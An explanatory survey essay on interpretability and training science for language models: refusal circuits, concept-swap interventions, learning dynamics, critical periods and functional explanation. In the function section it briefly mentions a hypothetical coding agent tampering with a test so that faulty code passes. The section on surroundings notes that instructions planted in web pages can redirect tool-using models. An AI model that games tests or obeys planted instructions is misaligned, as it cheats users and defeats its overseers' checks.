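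Activating the features for unfamiliar names in the Jordan prompt was not enough to make Claude decline. The interventions that did work often had to push features far beyond their normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. They also report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from those successes. The case is good evidence that this circuit exists in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it doesn't show how many of the model's refusals the circuit explains.

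### Swapping a spider for an ant

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports how often its interventions work and introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each token in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand texts, to produce that token now or later. Researchers can use these directions to read off words the model never writes.

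One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations. If *s* is the amount of "spider" and *a* the amount of "ant", the swap is

*h*(new) = *h*(old) + (*s* − *a*)(*v*(ant) − *v*(spider))

and it leaves everything else in the activations as it was. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

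They repeated this with 50 prompts that also required an unstated intermediate step, picking each replacement at random from the same category. The predicted answer ranked first in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number. If the direction for "spider" simply contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

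A further experiment shows why reading a concept off a model's activations isn't enough to establish that a behaviour depends on it. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was just as readable in the activations during this task, but the continuation did not depend on it.

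The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and even in the larger models three swaps in ten failed. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside reader, calls the lens an imperfect approximation and warns that it may not help in a given investigation, though it adds that the same is true of nearly every existing technique.

### The comparison with neuroethology

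Neuroethologists study how nervous systems produce an animal's natural behaviour, and many of their methods resemble experiments on trained networks. They may intervene on a candidate part, for example by damaging HVC, a brain region, to see whether a canary can still sing. The damage is lasting, however, and the bird ages and learns between tests. In a network, a researcher can suppress a feature for a single word and then restore it. The researcher can also record every activation, and run the same prompt twice with the same settings so that the intervention is the only difference between the runs.

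A complete record of a system's parts does not guarantee an explanation of its behaviour. He and colleagues recall that biologists have mapped every neuron and connection in the worm *C. elegans*, but the map alone did not explain how the worm behaves. A network's weights are a wiring diagram of this kind. He and colleagues also complain that interpretability researchers tend to map functions onto structures before working out what problem the system is solving in its environment. Neuroethologists, by contrast, usually start from the behaviour.

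Animals are also easier to study because their parts exist before anyone studies them. A nerve cell has a membrane, and an anatomist can find HVC without knowing anything about song. Lindsey and colleagues compare features to cells but warn against taking the comparison too literally, because nobody has a precise definition of a feature. The features a researcher finds also depend partly on the tool. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists as a known problem that the same method can find different features when it starts from different random numbers.

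Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, showed how misleading features can be. They studied sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. Because there are too many features to label by hand, researchers often have a language model describe what each feature responds to. To score a description, they give a language model texts with some tokens marked and have it judge, from the description alone, whether the feature was active on those tokens.

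Heap and colleagues applied this procedure to language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and to copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The random copies cannot predict text, yet in many settings, especially in the larger models, their features scored similarly to those of the trained models. Scores fell to about chance when the researchers replaced the input with noise, so the procedure does not give high scores to everything.

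One possible reason is that text already has structure that a random network passes on. A feature that is active only on one particular word is easy to describe, whether or not the network does anything useful with it. But the researchers also measured how many different tokens each feature responds to, and this number grew in the later layers of the trained models but not in those of the random copies. Training therefore does change the features, though the usual average score can fail to reflect this.

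A feature can therefore have an accurate label in a network that has no competent behaviour to explain. This is a serious problem for studies that only label features. It matters less for the Batkin case, where the evidence is how changing the features affected Claude's answers.

### The surroundings

The causes of a network's output include things outside it, just as a cold front helped cause Mayr's warbler to leave. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name Michael Batkin's sport only when asked in a chat format. When Lindsey and colleagues removed the format and gave the model the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "pickleball", though its weights were the same. The chat format prepares the model to decline, as shortening days prepared the warbler to leave, and a familiar name can then cancel the refusal.

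The task also changes which internal states matter. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model text with lines of a regular length. When the model continued the text, it broke its lines at about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When they asked it for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered 46. Swapping the forties for the sixties in the model's internal states changed this answer to 65 but did not affect where the model broke its lines.

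The text a model writes becomes part of its surroundings. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest readable concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, its performance on mathematical word problems fell much less if it wrote out its working than if it had to answer at once. They think the written steps held intermediate results that the network would otherwise have had to keep in its activations.

Models that use tools receive much of their input from outside sources. A search engine may return a web page in which someone has planted instructions. Cherep and colleagues found that the prices and ratings on a shop's pages can change what an AI agent buys. When several agents interact, as trading programs do in a flash crash, each one's output becomes another's input. Current methods for explaining a model's behaviour are poorly suited to such cases. According to Barez and colleagues, most methods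 for finding circuits explain how a network produces one particular token, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to explain.

### Different mechanisms for the same answers

Other models may decline questions in a different way from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten openly available models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They gave them a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions, and compared two scores just before each model began its reply:

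Δ = *z*(answer) − *z*(decline)

Here *z*(answer) is the model's score for the likeliest first token of an answer, and *z*(decline) is its score for the likeliest first token of a phrase such as "I don't know". A positive Δ means the model is about to answer. On average, Δ was positive for 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions.

Because each layer adds to the activations, Δ is approximately a sum of contributions from the attention heads and MLPs. The researchers put an adjustable gate on each component and found that a small group, typically about 5 per cent, mattered most to the decision. Components that favour answering were more common in the earlier layers, while those that favour declining acted mainly towards the end, often too weakly to reverse the decision.

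A component's label can mislead. Strengthening the components that favour answering made the models answer more often, as expected. Removing them should have made the models decline more often, but far more replies switched from declining to answering (31.7 per cent) than the other way (3.4 per cent). Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components also help the models tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Removing them damaged this ability more than removing the same number of random components did. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* warns that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it computes.

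In Claude 3.5 Haiku, declining seems to be the default, which familiar names suppress. In the ten open models, the tendency to answer builds up first and a late correction sometimes stops it. The models may work differently, but the two studies also used different methods and kinds of question, and a single model might contain both mechanisms. Barez and colleagues also caution that other circuits may fit the same evidence equally well.

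Even a complete and correct description of a circuit would not explain why a model has that circuit rather than another that produces the same behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds along separate paths, one for the last digit of the sum and another for its rough size. A cash register that carries digits can give the same sum, so the sum does not explain why Claude uses these paths instead. Claude also refuses by default, but a model that answered by default and stopped at unfamiliar names could give the same replies. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning added the default refusal to a network that pretraining had taught to guess. Testing that would require evidence from training, such as a comparison of checkpoints.

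## Development: how training builds a behaviour

Checkpoints show when a network acquired a behaviour, but not why it did so at that point in training. For one very simple kind of network, Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli used the structure of the training data to calculate exactly the order in which the network learns things and how long each takes.

### Calculating the course of learning

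*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) studies networks that only multiply and add. Ordinary networks also contain nonlinear steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Without such steps, a second layer of weights adds nothing to what a network can compute, but it does change how the network learns.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, give the example of a network that learns about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. It receives one of the four as input and must output its properties, such as whether it can move, fly or swim. The properties form patterns. One pattern separates the animals from the plants, another the bird from the fish, and another the tree from the flower. Each has a strength *s*, which is larger the more of the data the pattern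 accounts for. (Mathematically, *s* is a singular value of the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs.)

Let *a* be the amount of a pattern that the network has learned so far. It starts at a small value *a*₀ and rises towards *s*. Because the signal passes through both layers, *a* is the product of a weight in the first layer and a weight in the second. Gradient descent changes each of these weights in proportion to the other weight and to the remaining error, *s* − *a*. If the two weights start out equal, then

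τ d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)

where *t* is training time and τ is a constant that is larger when the training steps are smaller. Learning is slow at first because *a* is tiny, then speeds up, and slows again as the error runs out. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

*a*(*t*) = *s* · *E* / (*E* − 1 + *s*/*a*₀), with *E* = exp(2*st*/τ)

The network has learned half of the pattern when *a*(*t*) = *s*/2. This requires *E* = *s*/*a*₀ − 1, which happens at

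*t*(half) = (τ/2*s*) · ln(*s*/*a*₀ − 1)

If two patterns have strengths 4 and 1 and both start at 0.001, the network has learned half of the strong pattern at (τ/8) · ln 3999, or about 1.04τ, and half of the weak one at (τ/2) · ln 999, or about 3.45τ. The periods in which it learns them hardly overlap: at 1.31τ, it has learned 90 per cent of the strong pattern and only about 1 per cent of the weak one.

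The formula also explains why learning can look like a series of sudden steps. If both patterns start at a millionth instead of a thousandth, they reach their halfway points later, at about 1.90τ and 6.91τ, but the climb from 10 to 90 per cent still takes about 0.55τ and 2.20τ. A network can therefore seem to learn nothing for a long time and then learn something quickly, although the training rule does not change.

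In a network with a single layer of weights, each weight instead changes in proportion to the error alone, and the network is halfway through learning both patterns at about 0.69τ. So the second layer and the structure of the data together cause the network to learn strong patterns first.

A two-layer network also makes mistakes that nothing in its data supports. When it has learned to tell animals from plants but not yet birds from fish, it raises its estimate that a salmon can fly. It corrects this only when it learns the finer distinction. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children who believe that worms have bones, and they prove that a single-layer network never goes through such a phase.

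The derivation assumes small random starting weights, small steps, inputs that are uncorrelated with one another, and patterns that do not interfere while the network is learning them. Simulated linear networks with ordinary random starting weights stayed close to the calculated curves. So did a nonlinear network on the same task, although Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the problem. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) treats deep linear networks as a workable model specifically of how depth affects learning, which seems right. The derivation proves that a network can develop in a fixed order without anyone programming that order, but it can't be used to predict when a language model will learn grammar.

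Networks with nonlinear steps often learn in a similar order. The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which networks first learned the differences between class averages, then how pairs of input features vary together, and later more complicated statistics. It also describes OpenFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. OpenFold's early checkpoints produce flattened versions of its final predictions, as if it learned one spatial dimension after another. The paper describes whether existing theory could have predicted this as an open problem.

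### The same phases in three architectures

For language models, the evidence comes from observation. Researchers can describe a partly trained language model by comparing it with an n-gram model, which predicts a word from how often it followed the previous *n* − 1 words in some body of text. A 1-gram model uses only the overall frequency of each word, so it always rates "the" as more likely than "zoologist". A 5-gram model uses the four preceding words.

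In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained 18 small models and saved 73 checkpoints of each. Six were transformers, six used the Mamba architecture, and six used RWKV, a recurrent network that reads text in order and carries a running summary forward. The researchers added checkpoints of existing transformers with up to 12 billion weights. They recorded the probability that each checkpoint gave to tens of thousands of words in sentences that did not occur in the training data.

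Every model's predictions most closely resembled those of a 1-gram model first, then a 2-gram model, and so on up to 5-grams, the longest the researchers tested. A second analysis combined three simple quantities: a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. The influence of frequency rose steeply in the first phase, then fell in the second as the influence of 5-gram probability rose. Both levelled off in the third. At the peak of the first phase, the three quantities together explained between 86 and 98 per cent of the variation in a model's predictions. After the earliest training steps, they always explained at least half.

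Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may determine the sequence of development, because such different architectures developed alike. The comparison supports this suggestion, since the three sets of models trained on the same text in the same order. However, the Mamba and RWKV models had fewer than 170 million weights and trained on only about two billion tokens, so larger models might develop differently. A model can also make predictions that resemble 5-gram predictions without containing a table of five-word sequences.

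The order is roughly what one would expect from the linear theory, because knowing word frequencies helps with every prediction, while knowing a particular five-word sequence helps with very few. But nobody has derived these phases from the theory. Biderman and colleagues mention a simpler possible explanation, that networks favour whatever occurs most often in their data, and simple patterns happen to be the most common.

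Models that go through the same phases can still differ. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, describes a 2025 study in which Fehlauer and co-authors compared models trained on the same data in the same order but from different random starting weights. The models' predictions converged sharply, then drifted apart, and in the larger models slowly converged again. Trott guesses that the models first agree because they all learn simple word statistics, then diverge as they begin to generalise differently.

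### Following features through training

Changes inside the network are harder to follow, because a feature found at one checkpoint may have no obvious counterpart at the next. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The crosscoder takes in activations from many checkpoints at once and describes them with a single list of features, giving each feature a separate direction at each checkpoint. The length of that direction measures how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint. The researchers applied the method to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, which are open language models released with their training history.

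Some features existed before training, which fits Heap and colleagues' finding that features in random networks can have convincing labels. These early features mostly faded. Most other features began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, and many lasted for the rest of training. The loss was already falling fast before step 1,000, and Ge and colleagues found that during this period the models learned little more than the frequencies of single words and word pairs. They therefore divide pretraining into a statistical phase and a later phase in which features form.

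Simple features tended to appear first. Features that respond to the previous token appeared mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and those that depend on the wider context mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. A language model rated the complexity of 100 features, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time each feature peaked. The tendency is real but weak, since rated complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in when features peaked.

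Ge and colleagues tested whether the features mattered for behaviour using sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb must agree with "teachers", not "desk". Features for plural nouns formed earlier in training than features that mark the end of the phrase between the noun and the verb. Removing a few dozen of the most important features disrupted the agreement, and keeping only a few dozen preserved it. These results come from one family of models and from simple tasks.

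### Rearing experiments

Observation alone doesn't establish what a behaviour needs to develop. Biologists found out what a young sparrow needs to develop its song by raising some birds out of earshot of adults. The corresponding experiment on a network is to train it again with something missing from its data, or with the same data presented at a different point in training.

Biderman and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind by Qin and co-authors, who varied the complexity of the sentences in the training text. The mixture determined whether the models learned the hierarchical rules of grammar or relied on shortcuts. The question "which data produced this behaviour?" is still ambiguous. A researcher can remove an example, reshuffle the rest and retrain to find out how the example affects networks of that type, or keep the original order to find out how it affected one particular network.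 The two effects can differ because data that comes late in training has more influence. Biderman and colleagues complain that studies often confuse them.

If a kitten has one eye covered early in life, it may never see well with that eye, but covering the eye later does little harm. Biologists call this early window a critical period and usually attribute it to chemical changes that make the brain less adaptable with age. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) looked for a critical period in image classifiers, which have no such chemistry. They trained networks on blurred images for varying numbers of epochs (passes through the data), then on clear images for 160 more. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the networks never fully recovered, and they made up to three times as many errors as networks trained only on clear images.

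The damage depended on the kind of deprivation. Turning the images upside down early in training did no lasting damage, and replacing them with pure noise did less damage than blurring them. Achille and colleagues compare the noise result with kittens raised in darkness, whose critical period lasts longer. They explain that a network trained on noise learns nothing about images, whereas one trained on blurred images wrongly learns that images have no fine detail.

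Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, connected these experiments to the mathematics of Saxe and colleagues. Their networks have two separate pathways, like two eyes, whose outputs are added together. Both pathways learn from the same remaining error, so whichever is ahead grows faster and leaves less error for the other. When the researchers froze one pathway at the start of training, the other learned every pattern. Freezing it late made almost no difference. When they froze one pathway early and also made the other permanently unable to carry one pattern, the first pathway later learned only that pattern. In a similar animal experiment, damage to part of the open eye's retina allowed the deprived eye to take over the corresponding part of the view.

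*Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to test whether any system that learns will have critical periods. It looks for two effects seen in humans. People who start a second language after childhood usually master it less well. Adults who move abroad rarely lose their first language, but children can, as did some Korean children adopted by French families. The researchers trained models on German or Finnish and on English, with 600 million tokens of each language. Some models saw both languages from the start, and others saw only one at first and then only the other.

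The models differed from people in two ways. Those trained on English late learned it at least as well as those trained on both languages from the beginning. When training moved from English to German or Finnish, the models also soon forgot nearly all their English. Training eight times as long on the first language did not prevent this. Both human patterns appeared when the loss for second-language training included a penalty for changing the weights that the first language depended on. The models then kept more of their first language and learned the second less well.

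Constantinescu and colleagues conclude that critical periods are not an inevitable result of successful learning. They do not conclude that the human critical period must be innate, because their models show only that learning is possible without one. The results for images and for language may be compatible. Kleinman and colleagues found that early training does harm when it leaves the network with crude features that work well enough on the later task that the network never replaces them. Training on blurred images can do this, whereas training on German probably gives a model much that is useful for English. In one of the language experiments, even Java, a programming language, prepared models for English grammar better than most human languages did.

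### Saphra's case for history

The retraining experiments concern how a behaviour arises. Naomi Saphra has argued that the history of training matters even to someone who only wants to understand the finished network. In the 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, Saphra gives that name to explaining a trained network without looking at how it developed. Such an explanation can assign a plausible function to a structure that does nothing, and that may be a vestige of an earlier stage or a by-product of training.

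The best example is selective neurons, which respond strongly to a single class of images, such as cats. Saphra explained in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* that networks performed better when researchers prevented these neurons from forming during training, even though they seem to be exactly what a classifier needs. Biderman and colleagues, including Saphra, cite later work that found the neurons are left over from early training.

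In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra describes what better evidence would look like. The tawny-flanked prinia is an African bird whose eggs have swirls and speckles that differ between females. The naturalist Charles Swynnerton proposed that these markings help a prinia tell its own eggs from those the cuckoo finch lays in its nest, whereas European scientists had taken them for camouflage. Several kinds of evidence now support Swynnerton's idea. The eggs of the cuckoo finch's favourite hosts have more individual markings than those of other birds. Egg patterns are more elaborate on continents where birds have laid in other species' nests for longer. When host species reached islands without such parasites, their eggs lost the markings over generations.

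Saphra applies the same standards to a structure in masked language models, which learn to fill in missing words. In this structure, some attention heads link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Earlier researchers had found that removing these heads hurt a model more than removing others. Yet in 25 models trained from different random starts, the strength of the structure had no clear relation to grammatical ability. Saphra and co-authors then tracked the structure during training and found that it appeared abruptly at around step 20,000, and that grammatical ability jumped soon afterwards. Altering the training to encourage the structure made both changes come earlier, and suppressing it throughout kept the models poor at grammar.

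Saphra concedes that causal claims need interventions as well as observations of training, because two things that appear together may have a common cause. Saphra also concedes that some claims, such as that a certain neuron responds to a certain property, need no training history. The paper recommends only that other researchers run the same analysis on several earlier checkpoints as well as the last one.

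### When the finished network is enough

Even with these concessions, a good intervention on the finished network can by itself establish a lot about what the network does now. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the model gave the answer they had predicted. A leftover structure with no present role could hardly have produced that answer. Removing an idle structure should change nothing, and researchers can test this too without the model's earlier checkpoints.

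An intervention provides less reliable evidence when its only effect is to make performance worse. Saphra points out that a network may stop using a structure only after other parts have adapted to its presence. Removing the structure then does damage, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the network relies on it for the task its label suggests. Testing a more specific prediction helps. If an attention head links a verb to its object, redirecting it to another noun should change the model's outputs in a particular way, not just make them worse.

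No experiment on the finished network can show whether the network needed a structure in order to learn something else, as an animal might need webbing for gliding before its descendants could develop wings. Nor can it show whether the network would have done better without the structure. For selective neurons, only retraining could answer that second question, because the other weights had adjusted to those neurons by the end of training. The three findings about grammatical attention heads are compatible, despite appearing contradictory, because they answer different questions. Removing the heads tests whether the finished model depends on them. Comparing the 25 models tests whether ordinary variation in the heads makes any difference. Changing the training tests whether models need the heads to acquire grammar.

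Experiments on training can also mislead, because a penalty strong enough to suppress one structure may damage other parts of the model, and that damage would itself leave the model poor at grammar. Saphra's most convincing result is therefore that encouraging the structure made grammatical ability appear earlier, since general damage would not do that.

A model's training history can also keep researchers from misreading a comparison between finished models. Saphra's co-authors had found that text classifiers trained from different random starts fell into clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that training had trapped each group in a separate region of the space of possible weights. But one cluster might instead have consisted of slower models that would join the other with more training. Earlier checkpoints supported the first explanation. Most models near the centre of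 either cluster were moving further into it, although some did cross to the better one.

The strongest studies combine both kinds of evidence. For instance, Trott and a co-author removed the attention heads that connect "lamb" with "marinated" from every checkpoint of a model. This made the model worse at interpreting "lamb" only at checkpoints after it had begun to learn the word's meaning.

### From explaining to predicting

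Barez and colleagues distinguish between studying training to explain it and studying it to answer questions about the finished model. Saphra's essay is mostly about the second, while the position paper by Biderman and colleagues is mainly about the first. They object to "fixing it in post", a film-making phrase for leaving problems to be corrected after shooting. When the image generator DALL-E 2 mostly drew white men in response to the word "CEO", its developer, OpenAI, secretly added words such as "female" to users' requests. The pictures became more varied, but the network was still biased.

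Some researchers would rather ask why a model developed a behaviour than why it gave a particular answer. They judge progress by whether they can predict a property before training ends, step in when training is going wrong, and eventually design training that produces the property they want. So far, prediction works well mainly for the loss, which developers can estimate in advance from a model's size and the amount of computation. Prediction has had more modest success with memorisation. Researchers predicted that models would be more likely to memorise text that appeared late in training. The first experiments found no effect of order, but better methods later confirmed the prediction. Even so, nobody can yet predict which passages a large model will memorise.

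Designing training to produce a chosen behaviour is a more distant goal. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show women in a given profession in the same proportion as official statistics. Matching that proportion in the training pictures does not achieve this, and according to Biderman and colleagues, no known training method does. They accept that products already in use need quick fixes before a theory is available, and they want a science of training to supplement those fixes. A harder objection to answer is that training may be too complicated and too random for a useful theory. The regular phases that language models go through in training are evidence against the strongest version of this objection, but the details could still be unpredictable even if the averages are regular.

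Biderman and colleagues also write that most research on mechanisms "neglects the ultimate cause of observed structures". By "ultimate cause" they mean the history of training, which Tinbergen would have called development and Mayr a proximate cause. We can't tell what a structure is for from its history alone. For example, knowing that selective neurons formed early in training explains why they are present, but not whether they are useful.

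The main practical obstacle is limited access. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely share checkpoints from the middle of training, and that seeing more than one training run of a large model is even rarer. Most of what researchers know about how behaviour develops therefore comes from small open models such as Pythia.

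## Function: what a behaviour was selected for, and what the system pursues

When Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to say which sport Michael Batkin plays, declining has at least three effects that could be called its function. In fine-tuning, replies like this one presumably lowered the loss or raised the reward. In use, the reply keeps the user from getting a made-up answer. It may also help the model spread, if customers prefer chatbots that make up less and developers reuse the same training data for the next version.

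Each effect comes from a different process. Training changes the weights of one network. A user's benefit changes nothing in the network unless a developer turns it into data or reward, for example by using user approval as a training signal. Whether a model spreads depends on the companies that copy, sell or withdraw it. The effects can also conflict. If a coding agent tampers with a test so that its faulty program passes, it raises its reward but cheats the user.

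### Selected effects and causal roles

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping seems to be its function. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of a thing is Z if the thing is there because it does Z, and Z results from its being there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping is the heart's function and the noise is a side effect. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander explained the "because" in terms of selection. On their account, a trait's function is its selected effect, the effect that led selection to favour the trait in earlier generations. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, which is why we can say it is failing.

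Robert Cummins gave a different account in 1975, in which a part's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of the larger system. Pumping is the heart's function in circulation. If we want to explain how a doctor can diagnose a patient by listening, the heart's noise has a function too. This causal-role account doesn't depend on the part's history, but someone has to choose which capacity to explain.

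In interpretability research, "function" mostly means causal role. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, the known-answer features have the role of suppressing the "can't answer" group, however they came to have it. Describing this role mostly answers Tinbergen's question about mechanism. Calling it a selected effect adds the claim that the features are there because of what they do, which requires evidence about the process that kept them.

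### Does training select anything?

Millikan's theory requires ancestors and copies, but a network does not reproduce while it trains. Justin Garson's 2017 generalisation of the theory removes this requirement by defining a function as an activity that contributed to a trait's differential reproduction or differential retention in a population. One of Garson's examples is the developing brain, which forms more connections between nerve cells than it keeps. Retention alone would be too broad a criterion, because hard stones on a beach outlast soft ones, yet their hardness has no function. The reference to a population is meant to exclude the stones, because members of a population must affect one another's chances of lasting.

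Parts of a network come close to meeting this condition. In the experiments by Kleinman and colleagues, for example, the two pathways competed for the same remaining error. Reinforcement learning fits better. The system tries several answers to a problem, a program scores them, and the next training step makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Training thus retains one way of answering over its rivals because it scored higher. Pretraining is a harder case because gradient descent calculates an improvement instead of trying out rivals, and its resemblance to natural selection needs separate examination. To assign a function to a disposition, it may be enough that the disposition grew because it lowered the loss.

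Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, uses training history in this way to decide what counts as success. The idea comes from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who counts an outcome as successful if it is the kind that stabilised the behaviour in the past, through natural selection, the survival of the individual or learning from feedback. For example, frogs snap at any small black thing that flies past. They kept this disposition because such things were usually flies, so a frog that catches something inedible has failed, even though it behaved as frogs normally do.

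Williams argues that the loss in pretraining depends on which word came next, not on whether the sentence was true. Pretraining therefore stabilises a disposition to produce probable text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, by contrast, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. If the raters prefer answers because they are true, truth helps explain why the model answers as it does.

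Suppose that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, few people notice, and nobody retrains existing language models. The models still answer "Warsaw" when asked for the capital. This is a success for a model that was only pretrained, because "Warsaw" is still what people would most probably write, but a mistake for a model that developers fine-tuned to answer correctly. The distinction affects how researchers should score experiments. Chen and co-authors altered the internal map coordinates of two pretrained models and counted how many of their geographical answers were true. Williams objects that they should have measured how probable the answers were.

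This gives a usable standard for pretraining, but the target of human feedback is less certain. Raters approve answers they believe, so if most of them thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would stabilise "Sydney". Truth would matter only as far as the raters could recognise it. A behaviour's history narrows its possible functions, but not always to one. Philosophers have argued for decades over a similar question about the frog, whether the function of its snapping is to catch flies, food or small dark things.

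### From eggshells to ciphers

Tinbergen's experiment with gulls' eggshells is a good model for testing a claim about function because there were competing explanations. A black-headed gull leaves its brood unguarded for a moment when it carries off a broken shell. It might do so because the shell's sharp edges could injure the chicks, or because the shell could slip over an unhatched egg or harbour mould. Tinbergen and his colleagues suspected instead that the white inside of the shell helped predators find the nest. If so, predators should take more of the eggs that lie closer to a broken shell, which the explanations based on sharp edges and mould don't predict. Predators took 42 per cent of the eggs that had a broken shell 15 centimetres away, 32 per cent of those with a shell a metre away, and 21 per cent of those with a shell two metres away.

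The experiment measured a current benefit. Evidence that the behaviour evolved for that benefit comes partly from the kittiwake, a gull that nests on cliff ledges few predators can reach and does not remove its eggshells.

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applies similar reasoning to language models, in an approach it calls teleological, from the Greek for "goal". Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year and do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend much less on buried food. The problem an animal has to solve predicts what it will be good at. It can also predict weaknesses when the problem changes. For example, people have back trouble partly because they walk upright with a spine that evolved for walking on four legs.

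Most of a language model's training consists of predicting the next word, a task called autoregression. McCoy and colleagues predicted that traces of this task would persist when people use the models for other tasks, even ones where probability should be irrelevant. Decoding a shift cipher is one such task. The cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a message has exactly one correct decoding.

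Bayes' rule shows why probability might matter all the same. The probability of an output given an input is

*P*(output | input) ∝ *P*(input | output) · *P*(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate decoding fits the cipher text, and the second how likely the sentence is in ordinary English. If the model could decode the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every candidate except the right one. When its decoding is imperfect, several candidates remain, and the likelier English sentence has an advantage. One of the test sentences was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cipher text favours "owl" over "own" by 9 to 1, but "own" is 50 times likelier in English. The combined odds favour "own" by 50 to 9. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, wrote "own". McCoy and colleagues claim only that a network's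 errors should resemble the results of this calculation, not that the network performs it.

The prompt gave GPT-4 the cipher's shift and an example. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, and 13 per cent when it was a scrambled string of words. When one word of a sentence was replaced with an unlikely word of similar spelling, GPT-4 restored the likelier word more often than it gave the correct one. With a shift of 10, which it had hardly learned, its output bore little relation to the message, and one reply was the beginning of Hamlet's soliloquy.

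GPT-4's accuracy at decoding shift ciphers depended heavily on the size of the shift. People use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers in online forums, Julius Caesar used 3, and 1 is the obvious choice for a textbook example. GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of messages with a shift of 1 and 76 per cent with a shift of 3, but only 2 per cent with a shift of 2. A person who could decode the first two would surely manage the third. GPT-4 also sorted 80 per cent of word lists into alphabetical order but only 32 per cent into reverse alphabetical order, which web pages mention about 150 times less often. For numbers, where ascending and descending order are about equally common, it scored 82 per cent on ascending order and 80 per cent on descending.

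These results don't all support the theory equally. Almost any learner does better at what it has practised, and people recite the alphabet better forwards than backwards, so the effect of a task's frequency is weak evidence about next-word prediction in particular. The effect of the answer's probability is stronger evidence, because the decoding rule is the same for every message. The restored words are the best evidence, because the theory predicted which wrong answer the model would give. This is comparable to predicting that eggshells nearer the nest are more dangerous.

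### What happened with reasoning models

Since GPT-4 was tested, developers have trained models by reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before answering. *Embers of Autoregression* argues that a full account of a model's function should cover every kind of training it has had, so this further training ought to change the pattern of errors.

Writing out steps only partly changes this. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that when GPT-4 decoded shift-cipher messages step by step, its accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, as expected if each extra step could introduce an error. But accuracy rose again at the commonly used shift of 13, and GPT-4 still decoded likely sentences more accurately than unlikely ones.

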